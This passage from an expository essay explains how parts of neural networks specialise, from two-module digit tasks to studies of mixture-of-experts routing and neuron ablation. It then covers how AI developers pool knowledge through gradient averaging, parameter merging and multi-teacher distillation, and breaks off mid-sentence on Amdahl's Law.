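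Choosing modules at random prevents collapse, but no module learns a particular rule. A router that ignored its input and chose experts at random would also satisfy the load-balancing penalties in an MoE model, at least on average. Load balancing may therefore be necessary for specialisation when the router would otherwise collapse, but it is not sufficient. Mittal and colleagues mention it as one possible remedy for poor specialisation, along with changes to the design and training schedule. They also found that both collapse and poor specialisation got worse as the number of rules grew, which suggests that training alone may not be enough to sort thousands of subjects into thousands of experts.

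Competition between modules may work better. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) adds two training goals, that each input use only a few modules and that different inputs use different modules. The modules came to respond to particular classes of input, with little loss of accuracy. By contrast, forcing most connections to lie within modules reduced accuracy and did not give the modules meaningful roles.

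### Two digits and one bit

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, studied a task that seems ideal for two specialists. A network has two modules of 25 artificial neurons each, and each module receives its own image of a handwritten digit. The network has to output one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module only one bit, indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

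The researchers controlled how separate the modules were by varying *p*, the proportion of possible connections between them that existed. For two equal modules with every internal connection in place, a standard measure of modularity is

*Q* = (1 − *p*) / (2(1 + *p*)).

It runs from 0 when the modules are fully connected to each other to 0.5 when they are completely separate.

| Connections in each direction | *p* | *Q* |
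|---|---|---|
| 625 | 1 | 0 |
| about 62 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| about 6 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.498 |

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They tested whether a module also held information about the other module's digit by training a second network to read each digit from the module's activity. They switched off one module and recorded which digit became harder to identify. They also kept one digit fixed while changing the other, and checked how similar each module's activity remained.

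All three measures gave similar results. Networks with a *Q* above 0.4, which would normally count as very modular, showed only weak specialisation, and specialisation rose sharply only when *Q* was close to its maximum. This may be because, as the table shows, a network with a *Q* of 0.41 still has about 62 connections in each direction. The modules need to exchange only one bit, but they can exchange all the information they have, since identifying a digit fully takes only log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

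The modules specialised more when resources were scarce. When both modules could see both digits, they began to divide the work once each had too few neurons to recognise both digits on its own. When each saw only its own digit, the number of connections between them affected specialisation most. These results fit the bottleneck argument's general idea that limited resources lead to specialisation. But they imply that parts with ample resources may not specialise, even if the task would be easy to divide. Similarly, small language models learned nothing from rare biographies, while larger ones learned them along with everything else.

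The modules also specialised less when the two digits were often the same, so that knowing one revealed a lot about the other. They specialised more when they had to recognise letters from two separate sets, because learning one set then helped less with the other. Real subjects overlap to different degrees, so we would expect a clearer division between, say, sound and vision than between physics and chemistry.

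Specialisation also depended on how the modules gave their answers. When each module had its own output and the more confident one determined the answer, a single module often took over this role. It needed information about both digits, so it counted as less specialised. Béna and Goodman point out that having one module determine the answer while the other supplies information is also a division of labour, which their measures do not detect.

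These networks are tiny, and large models might behave differently. Béna and Goodman looked for specialisation only in the two modules they had built, so they could have missed specialised groups of neurons that spanned both. They cite other studies in which parts of a network specialised even though its structure was not modular.

Separate functions can emerge before separate structure. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes a network that had to remember two independent streams of information. Although the task offered an obvious division, each of the network's two groups of neurons responded to a mixture of both streams. The groups took on separate functions only when training penalised them for carrying the same information, and the pattern of connections became more modular later.

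Béna and Goodman found that a module's role can also change from moment to moment. In networks where the modules exchanged a lot of information, each module specialised in its own digit until the modules began to communicate, and then its specialisation dropped at once. In another version, the digits appeared at different times. Both modules began to specialise in the first digit while it was the only one visible, but when the second appeared, its own module switched to it. Which digit that module seemed to specialise in would therefore depend on when it was tested.

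## What the experts in a mixture-of-experts model specialise in

Researchers have to study a trained mixture-of-experts model to find out what each expert does, and they have reached conflicting answers. Despite the name, engineers don't assign each expert a subject such as medicine, law or computer code.

The conflict goes back to two technical reports from 2024. The report on Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer, found little sign that text on different subjects went to different experts. The report on OLMoE, which has 64 per layer, found that text on different subjects activated different sets of experts. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) think Mixtral's experts specialise so little probably because of how the model was trained. Mixtral's developers seem to have started from a dense model and turned copies of its parts into experts,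 so the experts began as near duplicates.

### What the router responds to

A token's hidden state is the list of numbers from which the router computes its scores. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the hidden states of two tokens and *P* is the router's table of weights, then

‖*P h*₁ − *P h*₂‖ ≤ ‖*P*‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₂‖.

The bars around a list of numbers give its length, and ‖*P*‖ is the largest factor by which the table can stretch a list. Two tokens with almost the same hidden state must therefore get almost the same scores, and usually the same experts. But tokens with the same scores can have very different hidden states. Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, and the router scores expert 1 by the first number and expert 2 by its negative. The hidden states (3, 5) and (3, −5) are far apart, but their scores are identical.

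Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter version of this inequality and confirm the pattern in five models. They argue that medical and legal texts go to different experts because the model represents them differently, whether or not those experts store any medical or legal knowledge. Context also affects which experts a model uses for a word. In its first layer, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b uses much the same experts for "apple" in everyday text and in text about programming, but in later layers the experts differ more.

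They also examined 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems. Two models' solutions to the same problem activated sets of experts that overlapped by only about 60 per cent, no more than the sets activated by one model's solutions to different problems. Which experts run therefore depends as much on which model wrote the solution as on which problem it solves. But all the solutions were mathematical, so some experts could still specialise in mathematics as a whole.

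Routing could still have little to do with what an expert computes. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, give a reason to think the two are connected. An expert consists of hundreds of small units called neurons, each of which multiplies the hidden state by its own weights. When a token with hidden state *x* passes through an expert during training, the gradients are

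∇_r *L* = γ*x* and ∇_w *L* = δ*x*,

where *r* stands for the router's weights for that expert, *w* for the weights of one of its neurons, and γ and δ are single numbers. Both sets of weights therefore move along the line of *x*. If *x* is (2, 1), γ is −0.5, δ is −0.2 and the step size is 0.1, then *r* changes by (0.1, 0.05) and *w* by (0.04, 0.02). The next token that resembles *x* will get a higher score from the router and a stronger response from the neuron.

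To test whether experts use what the router detects, the researchers removed the router's direction from the experts' inputs, one layer at a time, without changing which experts ran. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, the loss rose 1.6 to 54 times as much as it typically did when they removed other directions to which the same experts respond. So the experts do use information that the router uses to select them, but the experiment does not show what that information is about.

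Ahrac and colleagues also found that the usual load-balancing penalty makes the router's weights for different experts more alike. They trained two models that differed only in how they balanced the load. The average similarity between experts' router weights, where 1 means they point in the same direction, was about 0.6 with the penalty and about 0.2 with a method that sends no balancing gradient to the router.

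### The same experts for every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found a group of experts that runs whatever the subject. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains, such as physics, the humanities, and business and law. For each domain, they listed the experts to which the router gave the most weight, then compared the lists by

overlap = (experts on both lists) / (experts on either list).

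The average overlap was about 0.87 in each of three models. Two of these models use eight experts per token. If two domains shared seven of their top eight experts, the overlap would be 7/9, or 0.78, so in these models most lists must have been nearly identical. The researchers call the recurring group a "standing committee". It appeared even in a model whose designers had added shared experts for common knowledge. The researchers conclude from examples that the committee handles grammar and the structure of reasoning, while experts outside it contribute knowledge of particular subjects.

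The study may exaggerate the overlap because, by default, it recorded the router's weights only at the last token of each question. By then, the model has read the question and is about to pick one of four answer letters, which is much the same task in physics as in law. This objection applies less to the study's further analysis of ordinary web text.

Other evidence also suggests that the experts a model uses to read a question are a poor guide to those it uses to answer it. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that a difficult exam question and an encyclopaedia passage about Wimbledon activated almost the same experts in the later layers of gpt-oss-20b. Once the model began to answer the question, its choice of experts diverged from those used for the passage. The researchers did not find a comparable pattern in a model without step-by-step reasoning.

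*DBES* (2026), a set of tests for expert specialisation, found clearer divisions by subject in some large models. In Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the experts used for medical text had a similarity of only about 0.2 to those used for other subjects, even in the first layer. In DeepSeek-R1, the similarity between subjects started above 0.9 and fell layer by layer. How far subjects share experts thus depends on the model, the layer and the tokens researchers examine.

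### Jobs smaller than a subject

A router might also sort text by something other than subject. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tried to describe what each expert does in a sentence. They first looked for passages in which the expert had a large effect, which they measured by multiplying its routing weight by the length of its output vector. The routing weight alone is not enough, because an expert with a high weight may have an output close to zero. An expert with a weight of 0.6 and an output of length 0.5 scores 0.3, while one with a weight of 0.2 and an output of length 10 scores 2.

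A language model labelled each expert using the 20 passages with the highest scores. It then used the label to judge which of 20 other passages had activated the expert. Most labels scored above 0.8 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The labels covered hundreds of experts in three models and fell into four broad kinds.

| Kind of job | What activates one such expert | What the expert makes more likely |
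|---|---|---|
| Binding parts of words | "amine" in "glutamine" | Word parts that continue rare chemical terms |
| Continuing a sentence | "and" in "boots and the like" | "like" and "alike" |
| Recalling facts about a domain | Patents and other legal documents | "patents", "inventor" |
| Enforcing a format | Formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language | Closing brackets |

Some experts are extremely specialised. One in a Qwen model responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Another, in OLMoE, completes the rules of role-playing games and connects "DR" with "Damage Reduction".

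The patent expert comes close to being a specialist in a field, so the researchers also tested how common such experts are. They grouped the model's vocabulary by meaning, first into 10 broad groups and then into as many as 5,000 narrow ones. They then compared *p*, the share of each group among the words an expert promotes, with *q*, the average for its layer. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

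JSD = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*), where *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2.

It runs from 0 for an expert that matches the average to 1 for one with nothing in common with it.

Suppose a layer promotes medical nouns, medical verbs, legal nouns and legal verbs equally often. An expert in medicine, which promotes only the two medical groups, scores 0.31 whether we sort words into two subjects or into all four groups. An expert in nouns, which promotes medical and legal nouns equally, scores 0 when we sort by subject and 0.31 when we use all four groups. A score that rises with finer groups therefore suggests that experts specialise in groups of words that are narrower than a subject or that span several subjects. In OLMoE's late layers, the score was far higher with 5,000 groups than with 10.

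Herbst and colleagues also found that individual neurons in experts are more specialised than those in dense models. They tried to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech, from a single neuron's activity. This worked better in OLMoE, which uses about a billion parameters per token, than in a dense model from the same family, which uses seven billion. However, they tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, which may have made the concepts easier to detect.

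In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) doubt that an expert specialises in just one topic. Text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so each expert has to cover several. To test whether those topics are related, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state down into a few active features from a large collection. Each feature tends to stand for something recognisable. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it. They also sorted all the layer's features into about 50 groups by meaning.

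If an expert covered one coherent domain, they reasoned, all 20 of its features would fall into one group. If its features were random, the expected number of groups would be

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6.

The actual average was 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. An expert's features are more closely related than they would be by chance, but they still span many topics. Expecting a single group seems too strict, because with 50 groups, medicine alone might take up several, such as anatomy, drugs and surgery.

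A model may work better if its router assigns unrelated topics to the same expert. Cookery and contract law seldom come up together, so one expert can store both with little risk that they interfere. An expert that covered two branches of contract law would more often have to handle both at once. Load balancing may also lead the router to combine unrelated topics when training batches are small, since it splits a batch on a single subject among all the experts.

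Lasy and colleagues used the features to write explanations of when the router selects each expert. They scored the explanations by how well a language model could use them to predict the selections. For gpt-oss-20b, these explanations scored 0.49, compared with 0.30 for explanations based on which tokens each expert receives, so even the better ones leave much of the routing unexplained.

Their account and the one-sentence labels can both be right, because the two studies examined different things. The labels came from passages in which an expert had its largest effect, whereas the features predicted whether the router would select the expert at all. An expert might have a large effect on LaTeX brackets and a small effect on a dozen unrelated topics, in which case both descriptions would be accurate.

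### Neurons for a subject, spread across experts

Zhou and colleagues offer a different explanation of why studies of whole experts disagree. Perhaps specialisation by subject exists, but in groups of neurons that do not coincide with the boundaries between experts. They gave each neuron an importance score for each domain:

importance = √(Σₜ [*p*(*t*) *a*(*t*)]²) × ‖*w*‖.

The sum covers every token *t* in a sample of text from the domain. Here *p*(*t*) is the routing weight of the neuron's expert, or zero if the router did not select that expert. The term *a*(*t*) is the neuron's activity, and ‖*w*‖ is the length of the weights through which the neuron affects the output. Suppose the router selects the expert for two tokens, with routing weights of 0.5 and 0.2, and the neuron's activity is 2 and 5. Then *p*(*t*)*a*(*t*) is 1 for both tokens. If ‖*w*‖ is 3, the importance is √2 × 3, or about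 4.2.

Zhou and colleagues applied the score to six models and nine groups of documents. Eight groups covered chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each as ordinary text and as multiple-choice questions, and the ninth was computer code. They split each group into two samples with no documents in common. For each sample, they selected the highest-scoring 6.25 per cent of neurons in every layer.

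On average, two samples from the same group shared 58 to 74 per cent of their selected neurons, depending on the model. Samples from different groups shared 15 to 24 per cent, and random selection would give about 6 per cent. In OLMoE, 4,096 neurons per layer are selected for each sample. Two samples from the same group share about 3,040 of them, two from different groups share about 970, and two random selections would share 256.

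The format of the text also made a large difference. The overlap between two formats on the same subject, such as ordinary medical text and medical multiple-choice questions, averaged only 35 per cent across the selection sizes tested, compared with more than 60 per cent between two samples in the same format. This supports the suspicion that a study of MMLU questions partly measures how models answer multiple-choice questions.

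The neurons for each domain were concentrated in some experts, with the tenth of experts that had the most holding 42 to 74 per cent of them. To see whether each domain had its own experts, the researchers looked at neurons selected for exactly one of the nine groups. They called an expert enriched for a domain if that domain accounted for a significantly larger share of these neurons in the expert than in the whole layer. For example, an expert might have 50 of these neurons, 20 of them medical, in a layer where medicine accounts for 10 per cent. Its share of medical neurons would be four times the layer's, but its other 30 neurons would belong to other domains.

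For a typical domain, 13 to 23 per cent of experts were enriched, and they held 66 to 83 per cent of the neurons exclusive to that domain. With nine domains, the average expert was therefore enriched for 1.2 to 2.1 of them. The router also sent these experts more text from their own domains than from others, by 4 to 26 percentage points of all routed tokens. An expert can therefore receive an unusual amount of medical text and still process a lot of text on other subjects. Researchers studying routing might classify it as a medical expert or a general one, depending on their threshold.

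### Is it the subject or the words?

Routing itself could produce some of these results. The importance score adds up over tokens, so if an expert receives more medical text, its neurons get higher medical scores even if they respond no more strongly to each token. The researchers corrected for this by dividing each expert's scores by the number of tokens it received. The difference in overlap shrank but remained large, with 49 to 64 per cent overlap within a group and 16 to 27 per cent between groups.

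If domains differed only in how much they used each expert, the neurons within an expert would keep the same order of importance in every domain, and the overlap between domains would be 29 to 49 per cent. The actual overlap was 15 to 24 per cent, so domains must use different neurons even within the experts they share.

Another possibility is that the neurons respond to particular words. Medical text contains "dose" more often than computer code does, so a neuron that responds to "dose" would appear to specialise in medicine. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only tokens that appeared in all 18 samples. Only 6 to 11 distinct tokens met this condition, depending on the model, but they made up 9 to 16 per cent of the text.

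With these tokens alone, the overlap between groups rose to 29–48 per cent, so common words explain some of what domains share. The overlap within a group also rose, to 72–86 per cent, and the gap between the within-group and between-group overlaps was still 74 to 91 per cent as large as before. The same token therefore involves different neurons in medical text and in code.

This control rests on very few tokens, but it suggests that explanations based on hidden states are compatible with those based on subjects. A token's hidden state carries information about the surrounding text, so a router that responds only to hidden states can still respond to the subject. For example, gpt-oss-20b comes to treat the word "apple" differently when the text is about programming.

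### Being selected and being needed

Routing statistics show which text each expert receives, but not whether the expert specialises in it. An expert may receive most of the medical text and add almost nothing to the output, or it may do something useful that other experts would do equally well if it were removed.

Experts that seem dispensable when a model reads text can still be needed when it writes. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick removed 20 of the 32 experts from each of the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b, keeping the 12 that a single paragraph had used most. The loss rose by less than 10 per cent on text that the model only had to read, but it rose substantially on the model's answers.

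In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) measure an expert's selection and influence separately. They call an expert a domain expert if the router selects it often and confidently for a certain kind of text. They call it a "driver" expert if slightly changing its routing score greatly changes the model's predictions. The two groups partly overlap. Both accounted for only a small part of the routing, and most experts showed little preference for any domain. The measure of domain experts is hard to interpret because, by its definition, a high score should indicate specialisation, but the researchers treat low scores as evidence for it.

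They then multiplied the routing scores of chosen experts by numbers such as 1.2 or 0.8. In the earlier example, where the two selected experts had scores of 2 and 1, multiplying the first score by 1.2 would raise that expert's weight from 0.73 to 0.80. Across three models, increasing the scores of domain experts raised accuracy by an average of 2.08 per cent, and increasing those of driver experts raised it by 3.00 per cent.

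Reducing the scores did more damage. On a test of recognising emotions in dialogue, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 61 per cent to 56 when Hu and colleagues turned down the domain experts, and to 51 when they turned down the drivers. They conclude that the drivers matter more, but Mixtral's accuracy fell slightly further with the domain experts turned down (to 43 per cent) than with the drivers turned down (to 44). Reweighting is also an imprecise test, because giving one expert less weight gives the others more, and either change might cause a fall in accuracy.

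Herbst and colleagues checked their labels differently. They wrote sentences in which an expert should promote a particular word, such as "room" after "the elephant in the", and calculated how much each expert in the layer raised the probability of that word. The expert being tested was usually among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, it did not run in 80 per cent of cases. This is weak evidence, because OLMoE uses only 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so an expert selected at random would not run 87.5 per cent of the time. The calculation also measures only what an expert contributed, and another might have promoted the same word in its absence.

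Ablation (removing a part to see what fails) tests this directly. Zhou and colleagues removed the 10 per cent of expert neurons with the highest scores for one domain, then tested the model on that domain. For comparison, they removed 10 per cent at random, or the 10 per cent with the lowest importance across domains. The table gives the results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in per cent. Where the last column has two figures, the first is for neurons selected with ordinary text and the second for neurons selected with multiple-choice questions.

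| Test | Whole model | Without the least important 10% | Without a random 10% | Without the top 10% for the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 96.3 | 97.6 | 95.7 | 0 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 96.7 | 96.7 | 95.4 | 0.9 / 1.1 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 76.4 | 76.6 | 76.4 | 63.4 / 38.4 |
| CEval (Chinese exams) | 83.6 | 83.8 | 83.2 | 76.4 / 40.0 |

The damage depends on which neurons are removed, not just how many. In all six models, removing the code neurons reduced scores on both programming tests to almost zero. Scores on the medical tests can mislead unless the model's answers are also checked. One older model's PubMedQA score rose from 15 per cent to as much as 46 after its medical neurons were removed. Before the removal, it had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, and the removal only changed which answer it gave most often.

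These experiments show that a model needs a domain's neurons to perform well in that domain, but not that it can do without them in other domains. The researchers tested each damaged model only on the domain whose neurons they had removed, and the removed sets included neurons shared by several domains. A model that has lost its code neurons might also fail at writing letters. Ruling this out would require showing that removing the code neurons harms programming much more than medicine, and that removing the medical neurons harms medicine much more than programming.

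The two Chinese results come closest to such a test. Removing neurons selected with ordinary Chinese text lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice exam by 7 points, while removing those selected with multiple-choice questions lowered it by 44. The neurons needed for Chinese exams therefore differ from those that matter most for ordinary Chinese text, but this is partly a division by format rather than subject.

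Routing can also stay nearly the same while the work inside an expert changes. Zhou and colleagues compared successive versions of OLMoE saved during training and found many cases where no more than 5 per cent of the routing shifted from one version to the next but the ranking of neurons changed considerably. Between the first and last versions from the main stage of training, the correlation between neuron rankings was only 0.34, where 1 would mean no change.

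### Experts and occupations

Goldfeder and colleagues are right that mixture-of-experts models contain specialised parts. They use these models to support a claim about fields and tasks, such as protein folding and laundry, but the parts do not correspond to fields. A medical answer draws on neurons in many experts across dozens of layers, including experts that close brackets and continue sentences. Many of those experts also process code or Chinese, and no part of the model could be separated out to answer medical questions on its own.

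This kind of division therefore gives little support to the idea that breadth requires a separate specialist for each field. An expert that helps with several unrelated subjects is itself something of a generalist. The fine division also fits the earlier finding that tasks can share some parameters and keep others separate. The studies do not show that the models perform well because of their internal specialisation, since none of them compared models that differed only in how much they specialised.

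Fields do compete for neurons when the model has too few. Zhou and colleagues removed half of the expert neurons from Qwen3-30B-A3B, keeping those that mattered most across eleven kinds of text. The smaller model retained about 91 per cent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 36 per cent on tests that required it to write an answer. When they instead selected neurons based on only five kinds of ordinary text, the model retained 80 and 62 per cent respectively, and its score on one programming test rose from 4 to 67 per cent. The complete model showed no such trade-off between the two abilities.

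## Copies, merged learning and division of labour among AI systems

If ten learners could copy skills to one another, each could study a different one of the ten crafts for 10,000 hours, and all of them would end up with a skill of 0.993 in every craft. That would take 100,000 hours in total, compared with a million if each learned all ten alone.

This assumes that the learners can pool what they know without loss. AI developers have several ways to pool knowledge, and some lose much more of it than others.

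### Pooling during training

The most common way is to pool gradients. Many machines hold identical copies of a network, and each processes a different part of the batch. If machine *k* computes the gradient *g*ₖ and there are *K* machines, every machine then makes the same update,

θ_new = θ_old − (η/*K*) Σₖ *g*ₖ.

This update is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch. The copies are identical again afterwards, so the one that processed French has learned as much from the geometry proof as the one that processed the proof.

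The only loss comes from rounding. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rounding the gradients for the models' experts to 16 bits, which halved the traffic between machines. Adding many numbers at that precision would let errors build up, so each machine added them at 32 bits. The larger model learned from as many as 94.4 million tokens in a single update. If a token is about three quarters of a word, a person speaking at Griffiths's rate of 150 words a minute would have to talk for almost 11 months without a break to produce that much.

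Machines can pool what they learn from practice as well as from reading. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes reinforcement learning in which each update uses 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. For an earlier model, the company ran more than 10,000 software environments at once to give the model practice in repairing programs. A software tool is an effector, and a company can run as many as it can afford, so the premise that an intelligent system has few effectors is false for this kind of practice.

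Tasks can still interfere with each other when copies of a model pool their gradients, because the copies together are one learner with a very large batch. If ten copies each study a different task, the averaged gradient gives each task only a tenth of the update it would have had alone. Taking larger steps makes up for this when the tasks need compatible changes, but conflicting gradients still cancel.

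### Merging networks after training

Developers can keep conflicting gradients apart by training the copies separately and combining them at the end. *MOPD-Router* (2026) describes parameter merging, which combines the parameters of separately trained specialists directly. The simplest version averages the parameters.

Averaging works badly in the earlier example of a network with two parameters. The specialist in task A is at (2, 1) and the specialist in task B is at (−2, 1), and each has a loss of zero on its own task. Their average is (0, 1), which has a loss of 2 on each task. The merged network keeps the second parameter, which was the same in both specialists, but the values of the first cancel out, removing what each specialist had learned separately.

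Averaging two networks' weights can fail even when both networks have learned the same thing. Suppose a network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*. It returns the input unchanged if *a* = *b* = 1 or if *a* = *b* = −1. Averaging these two versions gives *a* = *b* = 0, which returns zero for every input. Specialists that start as copies of one trained model and stay close to it are less likely to be incompatible in this way.

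Developers can also join networks side by side. In Branch-Train-MiX, they train copies of one model on different subjects and use parts of each copy as experts in a single mixture-of-experts model. They average the remaining parameters and train the combined model further so that its router learns which expert to use. FlexOlmo, a similar method, lets organisations train experts on data they do not want to share and combine the experts later. Joining preserves more of what each specialist learned than averaging does, but every new subject adds parameters, and the experts duplicate much of what they inherited from the original model.

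### Specialists that teach a generalist

Distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, can combine specialists without adding parameters. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an early case with a single teacher. DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability from an R1-series model, which worked through problems at length, to its general model V3. V3 learned to check and reconsider its work as the R1 model did.

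A year later, DeepSeek trained specialist models in six areas, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025): mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general work with tools, writing code with tools, and searching for information. All the specialists started from the same base model, and each received a large amount of reinforcement learning in its own area. The final model then learned from examples the specialists produced. DeepSeek reports that models trained on these examples performed "only marginally below" the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap.

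Studying a teacher's answers has a weakness, because a good teacher seldom gets into the difficulties that a student does. A student that makes an unusual mistake in the second line of a proof may never have seen an example of how to recover. In on-policy distillation, the student therefore writes the answer itself, and the teacher's probabilities determine a score for each token:

score = log(π_teacher(*y*) / π_student(*y*)).

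Here π_teacher(*y*) and π_student(*y*) are the probabilities that the two models assign to token *y*, given the text so far. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it only 0.05, the score is about −1.4, and training makes it less likely. The student gets a score for every token, while ordinary reinforcement learning often scores only the finished answer.

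The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how Xiaomi used this method with several teachers. The company trained specialists in areas such as mathematics, programming and search, then had the student answer questions from each area, with that area's specialist as its teacher. The table shows some of the scores. In the last row, the best teacher was a copy of the student from before distillation.

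| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (searching the web) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

A separate specialist was the best teacher on seven of the twelve tests in the full comparison, and the student matched or beat the specialist on five of those seven. The company claims that the method lets a student "perfectly master teacher expertise", but on BrowseComp the student closed only about a third of the gap. Its creative writing also got worse, so some trade-offs remained.

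*MOPD* (2026) compares the same method with others on a smaller model. The researchers trained teachers in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. The student closed 91 to 95 per cent of the gap between itself and the teacher in each area. It did better than a model trained on all three areas together, a model trained on them one after another, and a model made by merging the specialists' parameters. Its combined score was 5.5 points higher than that of the next-best method.

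In *Open-MOPD* (2026), researchers at Tsinghua University and ByteDance report that their student at first recovered only 35.6 per cent of the specialists' improvement. They found three causes. First, answers in some subjects are much longer than in others, so a 10,000-token proof counts 20 times as much as a 500-token reply to an instruction. Second, subjects take different amounts of time to learn. Third, the researchers were reusing scores calculated before the student's latest updates. After they corrected for all three, recovery rose to 83.4 per cent.

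Suppose a student starts with a skill of 0.39 in each of the ten crafts and its teachers have 0.993. Recovering 35.6 per cent of the difference would raise the student to 0.60, 83.4 per cent would raise it to 0.89, and 91 to 95 per cent would raise it to between 0.94 and 0.96. Pooling therefore loses some skill, but a student at the upper end would be close to a specialist in all ten crafts.

The method has spread quickly. *MOPD-Router* lists GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models that use it, and Xiaomi's *MiMo V2.5 Pro* describes a later model with about a trillion parameters that does too. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek dropped the stage in which it had trained one model on many kinds of task by reinforcement learning. It distilled more than ten teachers into one student instead, by minimising

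Σᵢ *w*ᵢ KL(π ‖ πᵢ),

where π is the student, πᵢ is teacher *i* and *w*ᵢ is that teacher's weight.

*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) points out that when a student model has several teachers, their gradients may conflict, so distillation can bring back some of the interference that separate training avoided. Developers reduce this interference by using one teacher at a time. In *Micius-Flash* (2026), for example, each of the student's attempts goes to one of four teachers, according to the type of task. But a question about the statistics of a drug trial belongs to both mathematics and medicine, and most current systems would choose its teacher by a single label.

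### Why laboratories train specialists first

The MiMo-V2-Flash report describes a "see-saw" effect, in which training a model to improve one skill can make others worse. Training specialists separately avoids this while each is learning, which is one argument for specialisation.

Training separate teachers would also be convenient for engineers even if the tasks did not interfere at all. According to *MOPD*, teams can develop teachers independently and in parallel. The mathematics team can then change its training without checking whether it has damaged the programming team's work.

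The final model's performance matters more for the bottleneck argument. DeepSeek made its specialists and its final model from the same base model, so they were presumably the same size. If six specialities had been too much for one network, the final model should have been clearly worse than each specialist in that specialist's area. DeepSeek reports that it was only slightly worse at first and about as good in the end. The final model benefited from the computation that went into all six specialists, but it had no more memory than any one of them. This suggests that tasks can share a finished network much more easily than they can share training.

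The evidence is limited because most of it comes from companies describing their own products, and the specialists were trained broadly before they specialised. Their areas also overlap. For example, training MiMo-V2-Flash on software repair also improved its mathematics, general reasoning and other work with tools. Less related areas, such as protein folding and laundry, would be a harder test.

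Still, the specialists in this process are temporary. Developers can even repeat the cycle by making new specialists from the finished generalist and distilling them again. A person who specialises in one craft for five years cannot acquire the other nine this way.

### Where copying does not help

A deployed language model normally has fixed parameters. If one copy works out how to fix a difficult program, the solution stays in that conversation, and the other copies learn nothing from it until the developer trains the model again. Even within a conversation, a model may lose its earlier reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 discarded its reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, so it sometimes had to reason through the same problem again. DeepSeek-V4 keeps its reasoning in conversations that use tools but still discards it in those that don't.

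Continual learning, in which a model learns new tasks one after another, would solve this if models did not forget earlier tasks. If the two-parameter network trains fully on task A, it moves to (2, 1). If it then trains fully on task B, it moves to (−2, 1), and its loss on A rises to 8, compared with 2.5 before any training. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. DeepSeek cited this risk as a reason for training V3.2 on reasoning, tool use and human preferences in one stage instead of three.

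One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines it with learning from several teachers. Developers can also freeze a copy of a model before further training and use it as a teacher for the old skills, which is not possible with people. MiMo-V2-Flash learned partly from such a copy of itself, but its creative writing still got worse, so this does not always work. Replay and frozen teachers also take computation, so adding a skill to a system that already has a hundred may require more computation than training the skill alone.

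Running more copies of a model does not widen the context window, which is the amount of text each copy can take into account at once. DeepSeek-V4 can handle a million tokens, so ten copies can read ten million between them. But no copy can compare a detail on the first page with one on the last unless another copy recognises that one of those details matters and passes it on.

Models may also reason worse well before they reach the limit. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes a test of reasoning over long texts full of distractions. As the texts grew from 16,000 tokens to 128,000, the score of an early version of MiMo-V2-Flash fell from 37.7 per cent to 29.0, that of one of DeepSeek's models from 50.4 to 25.7, and Kimi-K2's from 34.6 to 8.8. Longer texts also take disproportionately more computation, because ordinary attention compares every token with all those before it. Doubling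 the text roughly quadruples the computation. DeepSeek-V3.2 avoids most of this by selecting a limited number of earlier tokens for each new one. A large system with plenty of memory therefore still has to select what to attend to.

Time also limits learning in the physical world, because a robot needs an hour to get an hour's practice. Collecting the 1,700 hours of demonstrations in the Toyota study would take one robot about ten weeks of non-stop work. Seventeen robots could do it in 100 hours and pool the results, but that would require buying 16 more robots.

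More equipment does not help when each step depends on the result of the last. Amdahl's Law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a program runs on several processors, describes this limit. If a fraction *f* of the work can be sped up by a factor of *s* and the rest has to be done in sequence, then

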